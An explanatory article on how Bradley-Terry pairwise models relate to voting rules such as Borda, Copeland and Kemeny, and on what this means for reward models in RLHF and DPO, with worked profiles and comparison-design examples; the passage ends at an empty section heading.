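# Bradley-Terry Preference Models and Voting Rules: What a Pairwise Loss Recovers

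## What do a Bradley-Terry model and a voting rule each do with pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison records which of two items wins, such as the coffee a taster prefers, the chess player who beats an opponent, or the answer a reader picks as better. These comparisons are easy to collect where no measuring scale exists. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that dates from the 1920s, uses the wins and losses to give each item a numerical score. A voting rule, in social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions), turns a group's preferences into a winner or a ranking. Several well-known voting rules need only the same wins and losses, and they can give different answers from the Bradley-Terry model on identical data.

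### A table of who beat whom

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test that Dykstra published in 1960. Tasters compared four variants of one product, two at a time. Each cell gives the number of times the row variant beat the column variant.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 |
| Variant 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 |
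| Variant 3 | 39 | 17 | – | none | 56 |
| Variant 4 | 34 | 11 | none | – | 45 |

Write w_ij for the number of times item i beats item j. The preference share p_ij is the fraction of comparisons between i and j that i wins:

p_ij = w_ij / (w_ij + w_ji)

Variant 2 won 112 of its 140 comparisons with variant 1, so p_21 is 0.80. The majority margin of i over j is p_ij minus p_ji, so variant 2's margin over variant 1 is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A positive margin means that i has the majority. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, state margins as a difference in votes instead of fractions, which leaves the sign unchanged.

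The tasters compared variants 1 and 2 far more often than any other pair, and never compared variants 3 and 4. Data are balanced when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Dykstra's table is unbalanced, as are most data from outside a designed experiment.

### Noisy measurements or votes

Variant 1 beat variant 2 in 28 of those 140 comparisons, although variant 2 was plainly the favourite. Perhaps the variants differ in one hidden quality, variant 2 has more of it, and tired tasters sometimes report the wrong order by mistake. The table then holds noisy measurements of that quality, and the task is to estimate it. Or perhaps some tasters prefer variant 1, in which case the table holds votes and the task is to settle a disagreement. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not record who made each judgement.

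*Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) distinguishes panels that detect differences from panels that poll consumers. A detection panel tests whether a true difference exists, using perhaps three to ten trained judges who must each be able to repeat a judgement. A consumer panel is large and untrained, and it has to represent the market because its members' preferences are what the study measures.

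When the data record who judged what, disagreement can become visible. Bradley retells a small experiment from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on roast pork from hogs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet had ten comparisons per judge. For judge 1, diet 1 won once and diets 2 and 3 won seven times each. For judge 2, diet 1 won seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. Pooled, the diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which looks like a weak preference for diet 2. With the judges kept separate, the test statistic for any difference in preference is 9.58 on four degrees of freedom, and the pooled preferences account for only 1.07 of it. Nearly all of the rest comes from the judges' opposing preferences.

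If we treat the comparisons as measurements, diet 1's pooled score estimates a quality that both judges perceived inaccurately. If we treat them as votes, the score is a compromise between a judge who ranks diet 1 last and one who ranks it first. Fifteen judgements per judge are too few to establish much about pork, but the example shows that a pooled table can look like mild indifference when the judges have strong and opposed preferences.

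### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score r_i and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Many authors write the same model with positive strengths π_i = e^(r_i). The probability that i beats j is then π_i / (π_i + π_j), and the odds are π_i to π_j.

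This is a strong assumption about how the shares of different pairs fit together. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to the model. The first, from a 1955 paper by Good, starts from the transitivity of odds. If i is a 2-to-1 favourite over j, and j is a 3-to-1 favourite over k, then i must be a 6-to-1 favourite over k. A set of shares comes from Bradley-Terry scores exactly when it obeys this multiplication rule. A close rival, which goes back to Thurstone and Mosteller, replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, and in practice the fitted results are usually very similar.

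Real tables never fit the rule exactly. In the taste test, the odds of variant 2 over variant 1 are 112 to 28, and those of variant 1 over variant 3 are 15 to 39. Their product implies odds of about 1.5 to 1 for variant 2 over variant 3, but the tasters' actual odds were 46 to 17, or about 2.7 to 1. Bradley tested whether chance could explain discrepancies of this size across the whole table and found no reason to doubt the model (a statistic of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom). He also reported that, in his experience, the model usually fits food and consumer data well, and that when it fails, one of the items often has some characteristic that the others lack. Chance can explain the discrepancy only under the measurement reading, because a complete record of votes has no sampling error.

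To find the scores, a statistician looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, also known as the logistic pairwise loss:

L(r) = − Σ w_ij · log σ(r_i − r_j), summed over all ordered pairs of items

Each comparison adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to its result. A comparison adds 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 above the loser's and 2.13 if it is 2 below. When the lower-scored option wins, a wider gap between the scores adds more to the loss, so a fit can lower its loss by narrowing a gap without changing the order.

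Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) removes this ambiguity by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes each strength the odds of beating an average competitor. Bradley instead makes the strengths sum to 1, and neither choice affects the ranking.

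The loss also has a minimum at finite scores only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, as Newman explains. For example, i might have beaten an item that beat j, while j beat another item that beat i. No such chain leads to an item that has won all its comparisons, so its best score is infinite. For such data, analysts commonly add a prior distribution over the scores, which pulls extreme values towards the middle.

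For the taste test, the fitted strengths of variants 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Variants 3 and 4 were never compared, but the fitted model predicts that variant 3 would beat variant 4 with probability 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62. A voting rule that uses only head-to-head results has no entry for that pair.

With two items, the fitted probability equals the observed preference share. Six items have fifteen preference shares but only five free score differences, so the model has to approximate the shares, and it can rank first an item that loses a majority contest to another item.

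### Where the model came from and who uses it

The Bradley-Terry model first appeared in a paper on chess, Zermelo's *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), or "The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem of probability theory". The paper deals with tournaments in which the players do not all meet equally often, so counting wins is unfair. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier, reports that Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

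Zermelo also gave a method for computing the best-fitting strengths. It starts with equal strengths, then replaces each item's strength with its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent contributes the number of comparisons between the two items divided by the sum of their current strengths. The method then rescales the strengths and repeats. For variant 1 in the taste test, with every strength starting at 0.25, the first step gives 66 / (140/0.5 + 54/0.5 + 57/0.5) = 0.131, which becomes 0.137 after rescaling; further rounds bring it down to 0.108. This can be slow, and Newman's rearrangement of the same equation converges over a hundred times faster in some cases. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies the family that includes both methods. Whenever a finite best fit exists, both methods reach it, so the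 choice between them does not affect which item comes first.

Zermelo's paper had little effect at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the model independently in 1952, and Glickman suspects that the leading researchers of that decade did not know of Zermelo's work, since they did not cite it. Arpad Elo's chess rating system uses the same model with different units, so a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. The United States adopted the system in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s. It updates ratings game by game because players improve and decline. Hamilton and colleagues list later applications of the Bradley-Terry model to journal citations, animal behaviour, wine tasting, educational assessment and the choice of fonts.

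Public leaderboards of AI systems, such as Chatbot Arena, now use the Bradley-Terry model to rate systems from people's judgements of which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers also usually use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. They collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a learned function r that scores any response to any prompt. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)), the same expression as above, except that a neural network computes the scores. They then train the AI system to produce responses with high reward.

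Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the separate reward model with a quantity computed from the system being trained. This quantity is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the system gives to a response and the probability that a fixed reference system gives to it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the resulting loss, which is again the logistic pairwise loss.

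Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and usually a full ballot from each voter, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, and each evaluator sees only a few of those that are judged. Dai and Fleisig distinguish between generalising people's preferences to new outputs and aggregating the preferences of people who differ. In their account, RLHF research had concentrated almost exclusively on generalisation, which is reasonable only if evaluators do not seriously disagree.

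### Voting rules on a five-voter profile

Social choice theorists usually start from a profile, a list of every voter's ranking. The five-voter profile is:

- 2 voters rank A > B > C
- 3 voters rank C > A > B

All five voters prefer A to B, and three of them prefer C to both A and B. So p_AB = 1 and p_CA = p_CB = 0.6, where p_XY is the share of voters who prefer X to Y.

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item by majority. Here it is C, which wins each of its comparisons by three votes to two. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. The simplest example has three voters with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which every item loses to another.

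A Copeland winner is an item that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. At least one always exists, though several items may tie. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner, because it wins all its contests and every other item loses at least one. Margins don't affect the count, so a one-vote victory counts as much as a unanimous one.

The Borda score of an item is the sum of its preference shares against all other items. Textbooks more often define it with points. On a ballot of three items, the top item receives 2 points, the middle item 1 and the bottom item 0. An item therefore gets one point for each pairwise win on a ballot, and dividing its total points by the number of voters gives the sum of its shares.

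| Item | Majority contests won | Borda points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2·2 + 3·1 = 7 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| B | 0 | 2·1 + 3·0 = 2 | 0.0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 2·0 + 3·2 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

A is the Borda winner, even though three of the five voters rank C first, because all five prefer A to B. Two voters rank C last, and none rank A last.

The Kemeny rule selects a whole ranking, called a Kemeny ranking, with the lowest Kemeny cost. A ranking's Kemeny cost is the number of voters who would order a pair the other way, summed over all pairs. For a single ballot, this is the Kendall distance between the ballot and the ranking. The ranking C > A > B has a cost of 4, because two voters disagree with it on C and A, two disagree on C and B, and none disagree on A and B. The ranking A > C > B has a cost of 5, because three voters prefer C to A and two prefer B to C. The ranking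 A > B > C has a cost of 6, and the three rankings with B above A have costs of 9, 10 and 11. The Kemeny ranking is therefore C > A > B, which is also the majority order.

A Kemeny ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first if one exists. If the majorities form a cycle, any ranking must overrule some of them, and a Kemeny ranking overrules the set with the smallest total margin of votes. Several rankings may tie. Anil and Bao (2021) note in *Learning to Elect* that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast in every case as the number of items grows.

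A voting rule can be used to estimate a true ranking as well as to handle disagreement. Condorcet treated votes as error-prone reports of a true ranking, and Lanctot and colleagues recall Young's later proof that, under Condorcet's assumptions, the Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate of that ranking. The Kemeny rule and the Bradley-Terry model can therefore both serve as estimators, but they assume different things about the errors. In Condorcet's model a voter is equally likely to judge any pair correctly, whereas under Bradley-Terry mistakes become rarer as the gap between the two items' scores grows.

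### Three profiles for comparison

Three small sets of preference shares are enough to separate the methods. All of them have three items and balanced data.

| Profile | p_AB | p_BC | p_AC | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-voter | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | C beats A, C beats B, A beats B |
| Near-tie (e = 0.05) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | A beats B, A beats C, B beats C |
| Cyclic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

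The five-voter profile has a finite Bradley-Terry fit even though B never beats A. A beats B, B beats C at least once, and C beats A at least once, so the wins form a cycle.

In the near-tie profile, A beats both B and C with share 1/2 + e, where e is a small positive number (0.05 unless stated otherwise), and B beats C with share 0.90. A is the Condorcet winner for every positive e, but its majority margins are only 2e, or 0.10 when e = 0.05, while B's margin over C is 0.80. Twenty voters can produce the shares for e = 0.05 if nine rank A > B > C, two rank A > C > B, and nine rank B > C > A.

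In the cyclic profile, A beats B with share 0.80, B beats C with 0.60, and C beats A with 0.55, so the margins are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Twenty voters are again enough to produce these shares, with eight ballots for A > B > C, seven for C > A > B, four for B > C > A and one for A > C > B. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

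## Which voting rule does a Bradley-Terry fit carry out when every pair is compared equally often?

When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items in the same order as their Borda scores, including ties, although the fitted scores themselves differ from the Borda scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the sports version of this, calling it a "familiar result" that the model reproduces the order of teams' won-lost records when all teams play each other equally often.

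### From the loss to the Borda score

Suppose that each pair of items has n comparisons. At the lowest point of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For item i the derivative is

∂L/∂r_i = Σ [n · σ(r_i − r_j) − w_ij], summed over all j other than i

The first term in the brackets is the number of wins over j that the model predicts for i, and the second is the number that i actually had. Setting the derivative to zero therefore gives

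Σ n · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ w_ij

At the best fit, each item's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins. The prediction against any one opponent can be too high or too low, as long as the errors cancel across opponents.

Dividing both sides by n turns the right-hand side into the Borda score B_i. The left-hand side still leaves out j = i, so each item has a slightly different list of opponents. To remove that difference, add the item's comparison with itself, σ(0) = 1/2, to both sides:

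F(r_i) = B_i + 1/2, where F(x) = Σ σ(x − r_j), summed over all items j

F is now the same function for every item, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So if i has a higher Borda score than k, F(r_i) is greater than F(r_k), and r_i must be greater than r_k. Equal Borda scores give equal fitted scores for the same reason. With unequal comparison counts, predicted wins still equal observed wins, but each item has its own version of F, so comparing the values of F no longer determines the order of the fitted scores.

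### The fit to the five-voter profile

In the five-voter profile, A has 7 wins, C has 6 and B has 2. With C's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for A and −1.24 for B.

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 of 5 | 4.12 |
| A over C | 2 of 5 | 2.88 |
| C over B | 3 of 5 | 3.88 |

A's predicted wins sum to 4.12 + 2.88 = 7, as the zero-derivative condition requires. The model ranks A first and gives it a 58% chance of beating C, although C beats A by three votes to two and is the Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues use this profile to make the same point about Elo ratings.

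The fit preserves the order of the Borda scores but not their proportions. Stanford's chapter states that DPO raises the probability of each response in proportion to its Borda score, which is too strong. If the three items are responses with equal probability under the reference system, and DPO's constant is 1, the best fit makes A 1.36 times as likely as C, but A's Borda score is only 1.17 times C's.

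The fit misses C's majorities because the loss depends on the data only through each item's total wins, once the comparison counts are fixed. The totals are therefore a sufficient statistic for the scores. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber for the converse, that if win totals are sufficient, the model must be Bradley-Terry. Their argument reverses one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A. Each item loses one win and gains one, so the totals stay the same.

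Applying the swap to the five-voter profile gives A a 4–1 victory over B and a 3–2 victory over C, while C beats B 4–1. Five ballots produce these results if one ranks B > A > C, two rank A > C > B and two rank C > A > B. A is now the Condorcet winner, but the loss has the same value as before at every set of scores, so the fit is identical. Adding more voters with the same preferences, or using a better optimiser, would not help a Bradley-Terry fit distinguish the two profiles.

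### One pair alone and several pairs together

Minimizing the logistic loss on one pair of items alone always recovers the majority direction, which can seem to contradict the result above. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) restates this single-pair fact. If i beats j in a share p of comparisons, the loss is lowest when r_i − r_j = log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive exactly when i has the majority. If the pair is unanimous, the best gap is infinite.

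Because each item has a single score, the model cannot match the results for all three pairs at once. Matching the comparisons between C and A requires a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in C's favour, and matching those between C and B requires the same gap. But if C is 0.41 above both A and B, then A and B have equal scores, and the model gives a 50% chance to a preference between them that all five voters share.

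The Bradley-Terry fit puts A first because that gives a lower total loss. If we instead put C 0.41 above A and choose the best available score for B, the loss on the five comparisons between A and C falls by 0.31, but the loss on the other ten rises by 0.72. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) had already shown that a wider family of models, when fitted by maximum likelihood, does not always follow the majority.

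### When the scores are finite

In 1957, Ford gave an equivalent form of the chain-of-wins condition, which Hamilton and colleagues quote. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a simpler condition, that every item has beaten every other at least once. This simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the five-voter profile shows.

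If Ford's condition fails on balanced data, one group has won every comparison with the other, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the groups grows without limit. The Borda order also ranks the winning group above the losing group. If the losing group has k items, every item in the winning group has a Borda score of at least k, while no item in the losing group scores more than k − 1. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* averages each team's estimated probability of winning against all the others, which gives a usable number even in these cases. On a balanced schedule, this average is the team's observed share of wins.

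### Other links and other losses

The derivation also works for some losses besides the logistic one. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on a comparison whose winner has a score x above the loser's. If ℓ is smooth and strictly convex, and ℓ(−x) − ℓ(x) is a fixed positive multiple of x, then the zero-derivative condition again makes each item's Borda score the same increasing function of its fitted score. The difference is x for the logistic loss and 4x for the squared loss (1 − x)², so least squares also gives the Borda order. With m items and scores that sum to zero, the least-squares score of item i is (2B_i − (m − 1)) / m, where B_i is its Borda score.

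The exact result usually fails with a different link, the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. Suppose P(i beats j) = G(r_i − r_j), where G is an increasing curve with G(−x) = 1 − G(x). The maximum likelihood loss, −log G(x), meets the condition above only if G is logistic, up to a change of scale. Under the normal curve of Thurstone and Mosteller, an error in a predicted share counts slightly more when the scores are far apart.

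In a second profile from Lanctot and colleagues, one voter ranks A > B > C, one ranks A > C > B, two rank C > A > B and one ranks B > C > A. A and C have six wins each, so Bradley-Terry gives them the same score. A maximum likelihood fit with the normal curve puts A ahead, though by less than 0.01. If C's share against A rose from 0.600 to 0.601, C would have the higher Borda score, but the normal curve would still put A first. Such reversals happen only when the Borda scores are almost equal, which fits the usual experience that the two models give similar results.

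An and colleagues classify the exponential loss e^(−x) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − x) as "Borda-like", but the label is only loosely right. The exponential loss also breaks the second profile's tie in A's favour. On the original five-voter profile, the hinge loss is lowest when A and C have equal scores, both 1 above B's, even though A has more wins than C.

By contrast, the Fenchel-Young loss looks quite different from the Bradley-Terry loss but can produce the same fit. Lanctot and colleagues found that this convex alternative also puts A first in the five-voter profile. Its gradient compares an item's position on each ballot with its position after random Gumbel noise is added to the scores. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so an item's average position under the noise is a sum of σ terms. With complete ballots, the minimum is therefore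 the Bradley-Terry fit, up to the scale of the noise.

A wrong link does less harm under the measurement reading. If the preference shares came from one underlying score θ per item through some increasing curve G, then B_i + 1/2 would equal the sum of G(θ_i − θ_j) over all j. Sorting by Borda score or by a Bradley-Terry fit would then recover the true order without any knowledge of G. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses Borda counts in this way to test whether a language model's choices could come from a single score per item. This result does not cover the five-voter profile, because no increasing curve can produce its shares from one score per item.

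### Hidden context

Comparisons from different people usually go into a reward model without any record of who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the fitted model, such as the person's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse of attention. An alternative a has utility u(a, z), where z is the context. The pooled preference share of a over b is the probability that a has higher utility than b in a random context, with ties counted as half.

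Their theorem states that the fitted scores rank the alternatives by the Borda count of these pooled shares. If each context is one voter and all voters are equally likely, this is the ordinary Borda count of the voters' rankings. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and an unconstrained score for each alternative. It also allows a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r_i² on the scores, which guarantees a finite fit when λ is positive. The penalty doesn't change the order because it adds an increasing term to F. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem without the penalty.

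Some voting rules can't be computed from pairwise preference shares, because the shares don't record how each voter ranked the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider scoring rules, which award fixed points for each position on a ballot. Suppose two voters rank B > A > C and C > A > B in one case, and A > B > C and C > B > A in another. Every preference share is one half in both cases. A rule that counts only first places would return a tie between B and C in the first case and between A and C in the second, so it can't be computed from the shares alone. Borda's rule is the only scoring rule that can, apart from rescaled versions of it. Copeland's rule, which is not a scoring rule, can also be computed from the shares, so the choice of loss is what leads to Borda's rule instead of Copeland's.

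A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel, except where this affects their rankings. In one of the paper's examples, alternative a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Alternative b has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and c has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The pooled shares match the near-tie profile with e = 0.10, so the Borda scores are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5. The fit puts b first, although a has the highest average utility and a majority prefers it to each rival.

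Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches average utility if the deviations from each alternative's average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. This assumption suits random error but not groups with opposed interests. Without such an assumption, no method can guarantee the match from comparisons alone. If a is worth 0 to everyone, then b could be worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but b's average is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

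Because of this equivalence, preference learning shares Borda's known vulnerability to strategic voting. In the five-voter profile, C's three supporters could report C > B > A instead of their true ranking, C > A > B. The wins would change to 6 for C, 5 for B and 4 for A, and the fit would rank C first. Annotators who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to misreport, although they need some idea of how others will answer to do so effectively.

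In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues assigned each alternative a utility and, above a certain threshold, used a coin toss to either double that utility or reduce it to zero. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility, as the theorem predicts. They also fitted reward models to comparisons of chatbot responses labelled for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or a mixture of both. They tested these models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the mixed model in 25.1%. Mixing the labels clearly changed what the model rewarded, but many ways of combining the two criteria would give an intermediate figure, so the second experiment is not specific evidence for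 Borda.

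## How do the choice of pairs and the recording of labels change the rule?

The match between Bradley-Terry scores and Borda scores depends on every pair having the same number of comparisons and every judgement entering the loss separately. If a study compares some pairs more often than others, or records only the majority's verdict on each pair, the same loss can produce a different ranking from the same preferences.

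### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Let n_ij be the number of comparisons between i and j, so that i has n_ij · p_ij wins over j. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero now gives, for every item i,

Σ n_ij · [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij] = 0, summed over all j other than i

Each bracket is the model's error on one pair. The errors still have to cancel across item i's opponents, but an opponent it met 100 times counts 100 times as much as one it met once. The fit therefore follows the most frequent pairs most closely.

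Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, express the same fact as a distance. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a predicted probability q describes an event that happens with probability p:

KL(p ‖ q) = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Predicting 0.50 for a share of 0.55 costs 0.005, whereas predicting 0.85 for a share of 0.90 costs 0.011, so an error of the same size costs more near the ends of the scale. In terms of comparison counts, their theorem is

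L(r) = constant + Σ n_ij · KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)), summed over all unordered pairs

The constant does not depend on the scores, so minimising the loss finds the table closest to the observed one among all the tables of shares that Bradley-Terry scores can produce. This is a projection, like finding the point on a line nearest to a point beside it. The number of comparisons determines each pair's weight in the distance, and a pair that nobody compared has zero weight.

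Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They altered a set of preference shares so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the nearest Bradley-Terry scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the fits to the altered and original shares were about equally close to those scores (root-mean-square errors of 0.073 and 0.098, a difference within the noise). But the predicted shares were off by an average of 0.066 for the altered data and 0.028 for the original. More data brought the scores closer to their target but did not make the predicted shares correct. The target also depends on the mix of pairs, and changing the mix can change which item ranks first.

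### Designs for the near-tie profile

In the near-tie profile, A beats both B and C with share 0.55, and B beats C with share 0.90. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry fit returns for these same shares as the choice of pairs changes. C's score is fixed at 0 in every fit.

| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0 | A > B > C |
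| A–C and B–C | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0 | B > A > C |
| A–B and A–C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | A > B = C |
| All three, equally often | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0 | B > A > C |

In the first design, the share of 0.55 puts A above B by log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, and the share of 0.90 puts B above C by log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The fit matches both shares exactly and ranks the Condorcet winner, A, first. In the second design, A is 0.20 above C and B is 2.20 above C. The fit again matches both shares exactly, but it ranks B first.

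Each of these fits predicts a probability that is far too high for the missing pair. The first predicts that A would beat C with probability 0.92, but A's true share is 0.55. The second predicts that B would beat A with probability 0.88, but B's true share is 0.45. Neither error can be detected from the data used in the fit, because the model fits those data perfectly.

The perfect fit follows from which pairs are compared. If each item is a point and each compared pair is a line, the design is a tree when the lines connect all the points without forming a loop. A tree on m points has m − 1 lines, and m scores have m − 1 free differences, so the score gap on each line can equal the observed log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), without affecting the others. Every KL term is then zero. The number of comparisons on each line doesn't change this fit, as long as the shares stay the same and none of them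 is 0 or 1. Adding another line creates a loop. The gaps around a loop must sum to zero, but the observed log-odds usually don't, so the comparison counts determine which pairs are fit less closely.

A tree fit therefore agrees with the majority on every pair in the data. For any other pair, it adds up the gaps along the path between the two items, which assumes the multiplication rule for odds.

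Counting wins would not predict these rankings. With 20 comparisons per pair in the first design, A has 11 wins, B has 27 and C has 2. B also has a higher win rate than A, 0.675 to 0.55. The fit still ranks A first because A's wins came against B, a strong opponent, while most of B's wins came against C.

Between the extremes, the ranking depends on how much more often one pair is compared than the others. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of A–C and B–C comparisons, and more A–B comparisons. When the A–B pair has 3.5 times as many comparisons as each of the others, the model gives A and B equal scores and a 72.5% chance each against C. A's predicted win probability is then 0.05 too low against B and 0.175 too high against C. These errors cancel when weighted by the number of comparisons, since 3.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. B ranks first below that ratio and A ranks first above it.

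### Pairs drawn from a stream of responses

In RLHF, developers usually sample the responses for comparison from an AI system, so the responses that the system often produces appear in more pairs. Let π_i be the probability that a draw produces response i. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, n_ij is proportional to π_i · π_j. Substituting this into the zero-derivative condition, dividing by π_i and adding the response's comparison with itself, as in the balanced case, gives

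Σ π_j · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ π_j · p_ij, summed over all j, with p_ii = 1/2

The rest of that proof still applies, so the fitted model ranks responses by the right-hand side. This is a weighted Borda score, the chance that response i beats a response drawn at random from the system. It gives the ordinary Borda order when every response is equally likely to be drawn.

For the near-tie profile, A has a higher weighted score than B exactly when C makes up less than one eighth of the draws. If a developer updated the system so that it rarely produced C, a fit to new comparisons would move A above B, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

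### Data that follow the model exactly

The design matters in these examples because the three shares do not obey the multiplication rule for odds. If all the shares come from one set of Bradley-Terry scores, those scores make every KL term zero, whatever the weights. In this case, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) shows that for a fixed number of items, the fit converges to the true scores if the compared pairs connect all the items and the number of comparisons on each of those pairs keeps growing. Two studies with different connected designs then eventually agree.

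The design still affects how quickly they agree. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in the fitted score gaps using a measure of how well the compared pairs link the items. In their synthetic tests, rankings were reliably inaccurate when the links were weak. They could still be inaccurate when the links were strong, because items with nearly equal scores remained hard to order.

They also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the preferred response in each record comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋, the preference shares follow the model exactly, with scores r_i = log(p₊(i) / p₋(i)). For example, let A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the preferred responses, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the rejected ones. A's odds over B are 0.5 × 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.5 to 1, and B's odds over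 C are also 2.5 to 1. A's odds over C are 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 6.25 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds, as the model requires.

Conversely, any shares that follow the model could have come from such a process, but they may have come from a different one. Dependence between the two responses is therefore a sign that the shares may not follow the model, but it doesn't prove that they don't. Pukdee and colleagues give an example of such dependence, in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

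Their definition of following the model covers only the pairs that appear in the data. Any tree design with shares strictly between 0 and 1 meets it, so both two-pair designs above meet it even though they rank A and B in opposite orders. A good fit to the compared pairs is evidence about the uncompared pairs only if the design has loops that could have exposed a conflict.

Large datasets do expose conflicts. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight collections of results, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena. For most of the collections, they estimated ratings from one part of the data, then checked whether each player's own rating helped to predict results in the other part once the difference between the two players' ratings was known. Under the model it should not help, because the difference already contains everything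 relevant. They rejected the model in all eight cases. The weakest rejection, with a p-value of 0.001, was for the 129 AI systems in the Chatbot Arena data, where they used a different set of extra predictors.

A rejection does not show that the ranking is badly wrong, because a test on a large dataset can detect small departures from the model. The chess data cover about 185,000 players with an average of 125 games each. Players also improve and decline, so a model with fixed scores can fail over time even if it fits any single week's results perfectly. Tang and colleagues found that Elo ratings often predicted the next result better than more flexible systems that can represent cycles, mainly when each player had few games relative to the number of possible opponents. But they warn that Elo can fail to give a consistent ranking under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the majorities contain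 no cycle. Similarly, the majorities in the near-tie profile form the ranking A > B > C, but a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first if A and B never meet.

### Majority-vote labels

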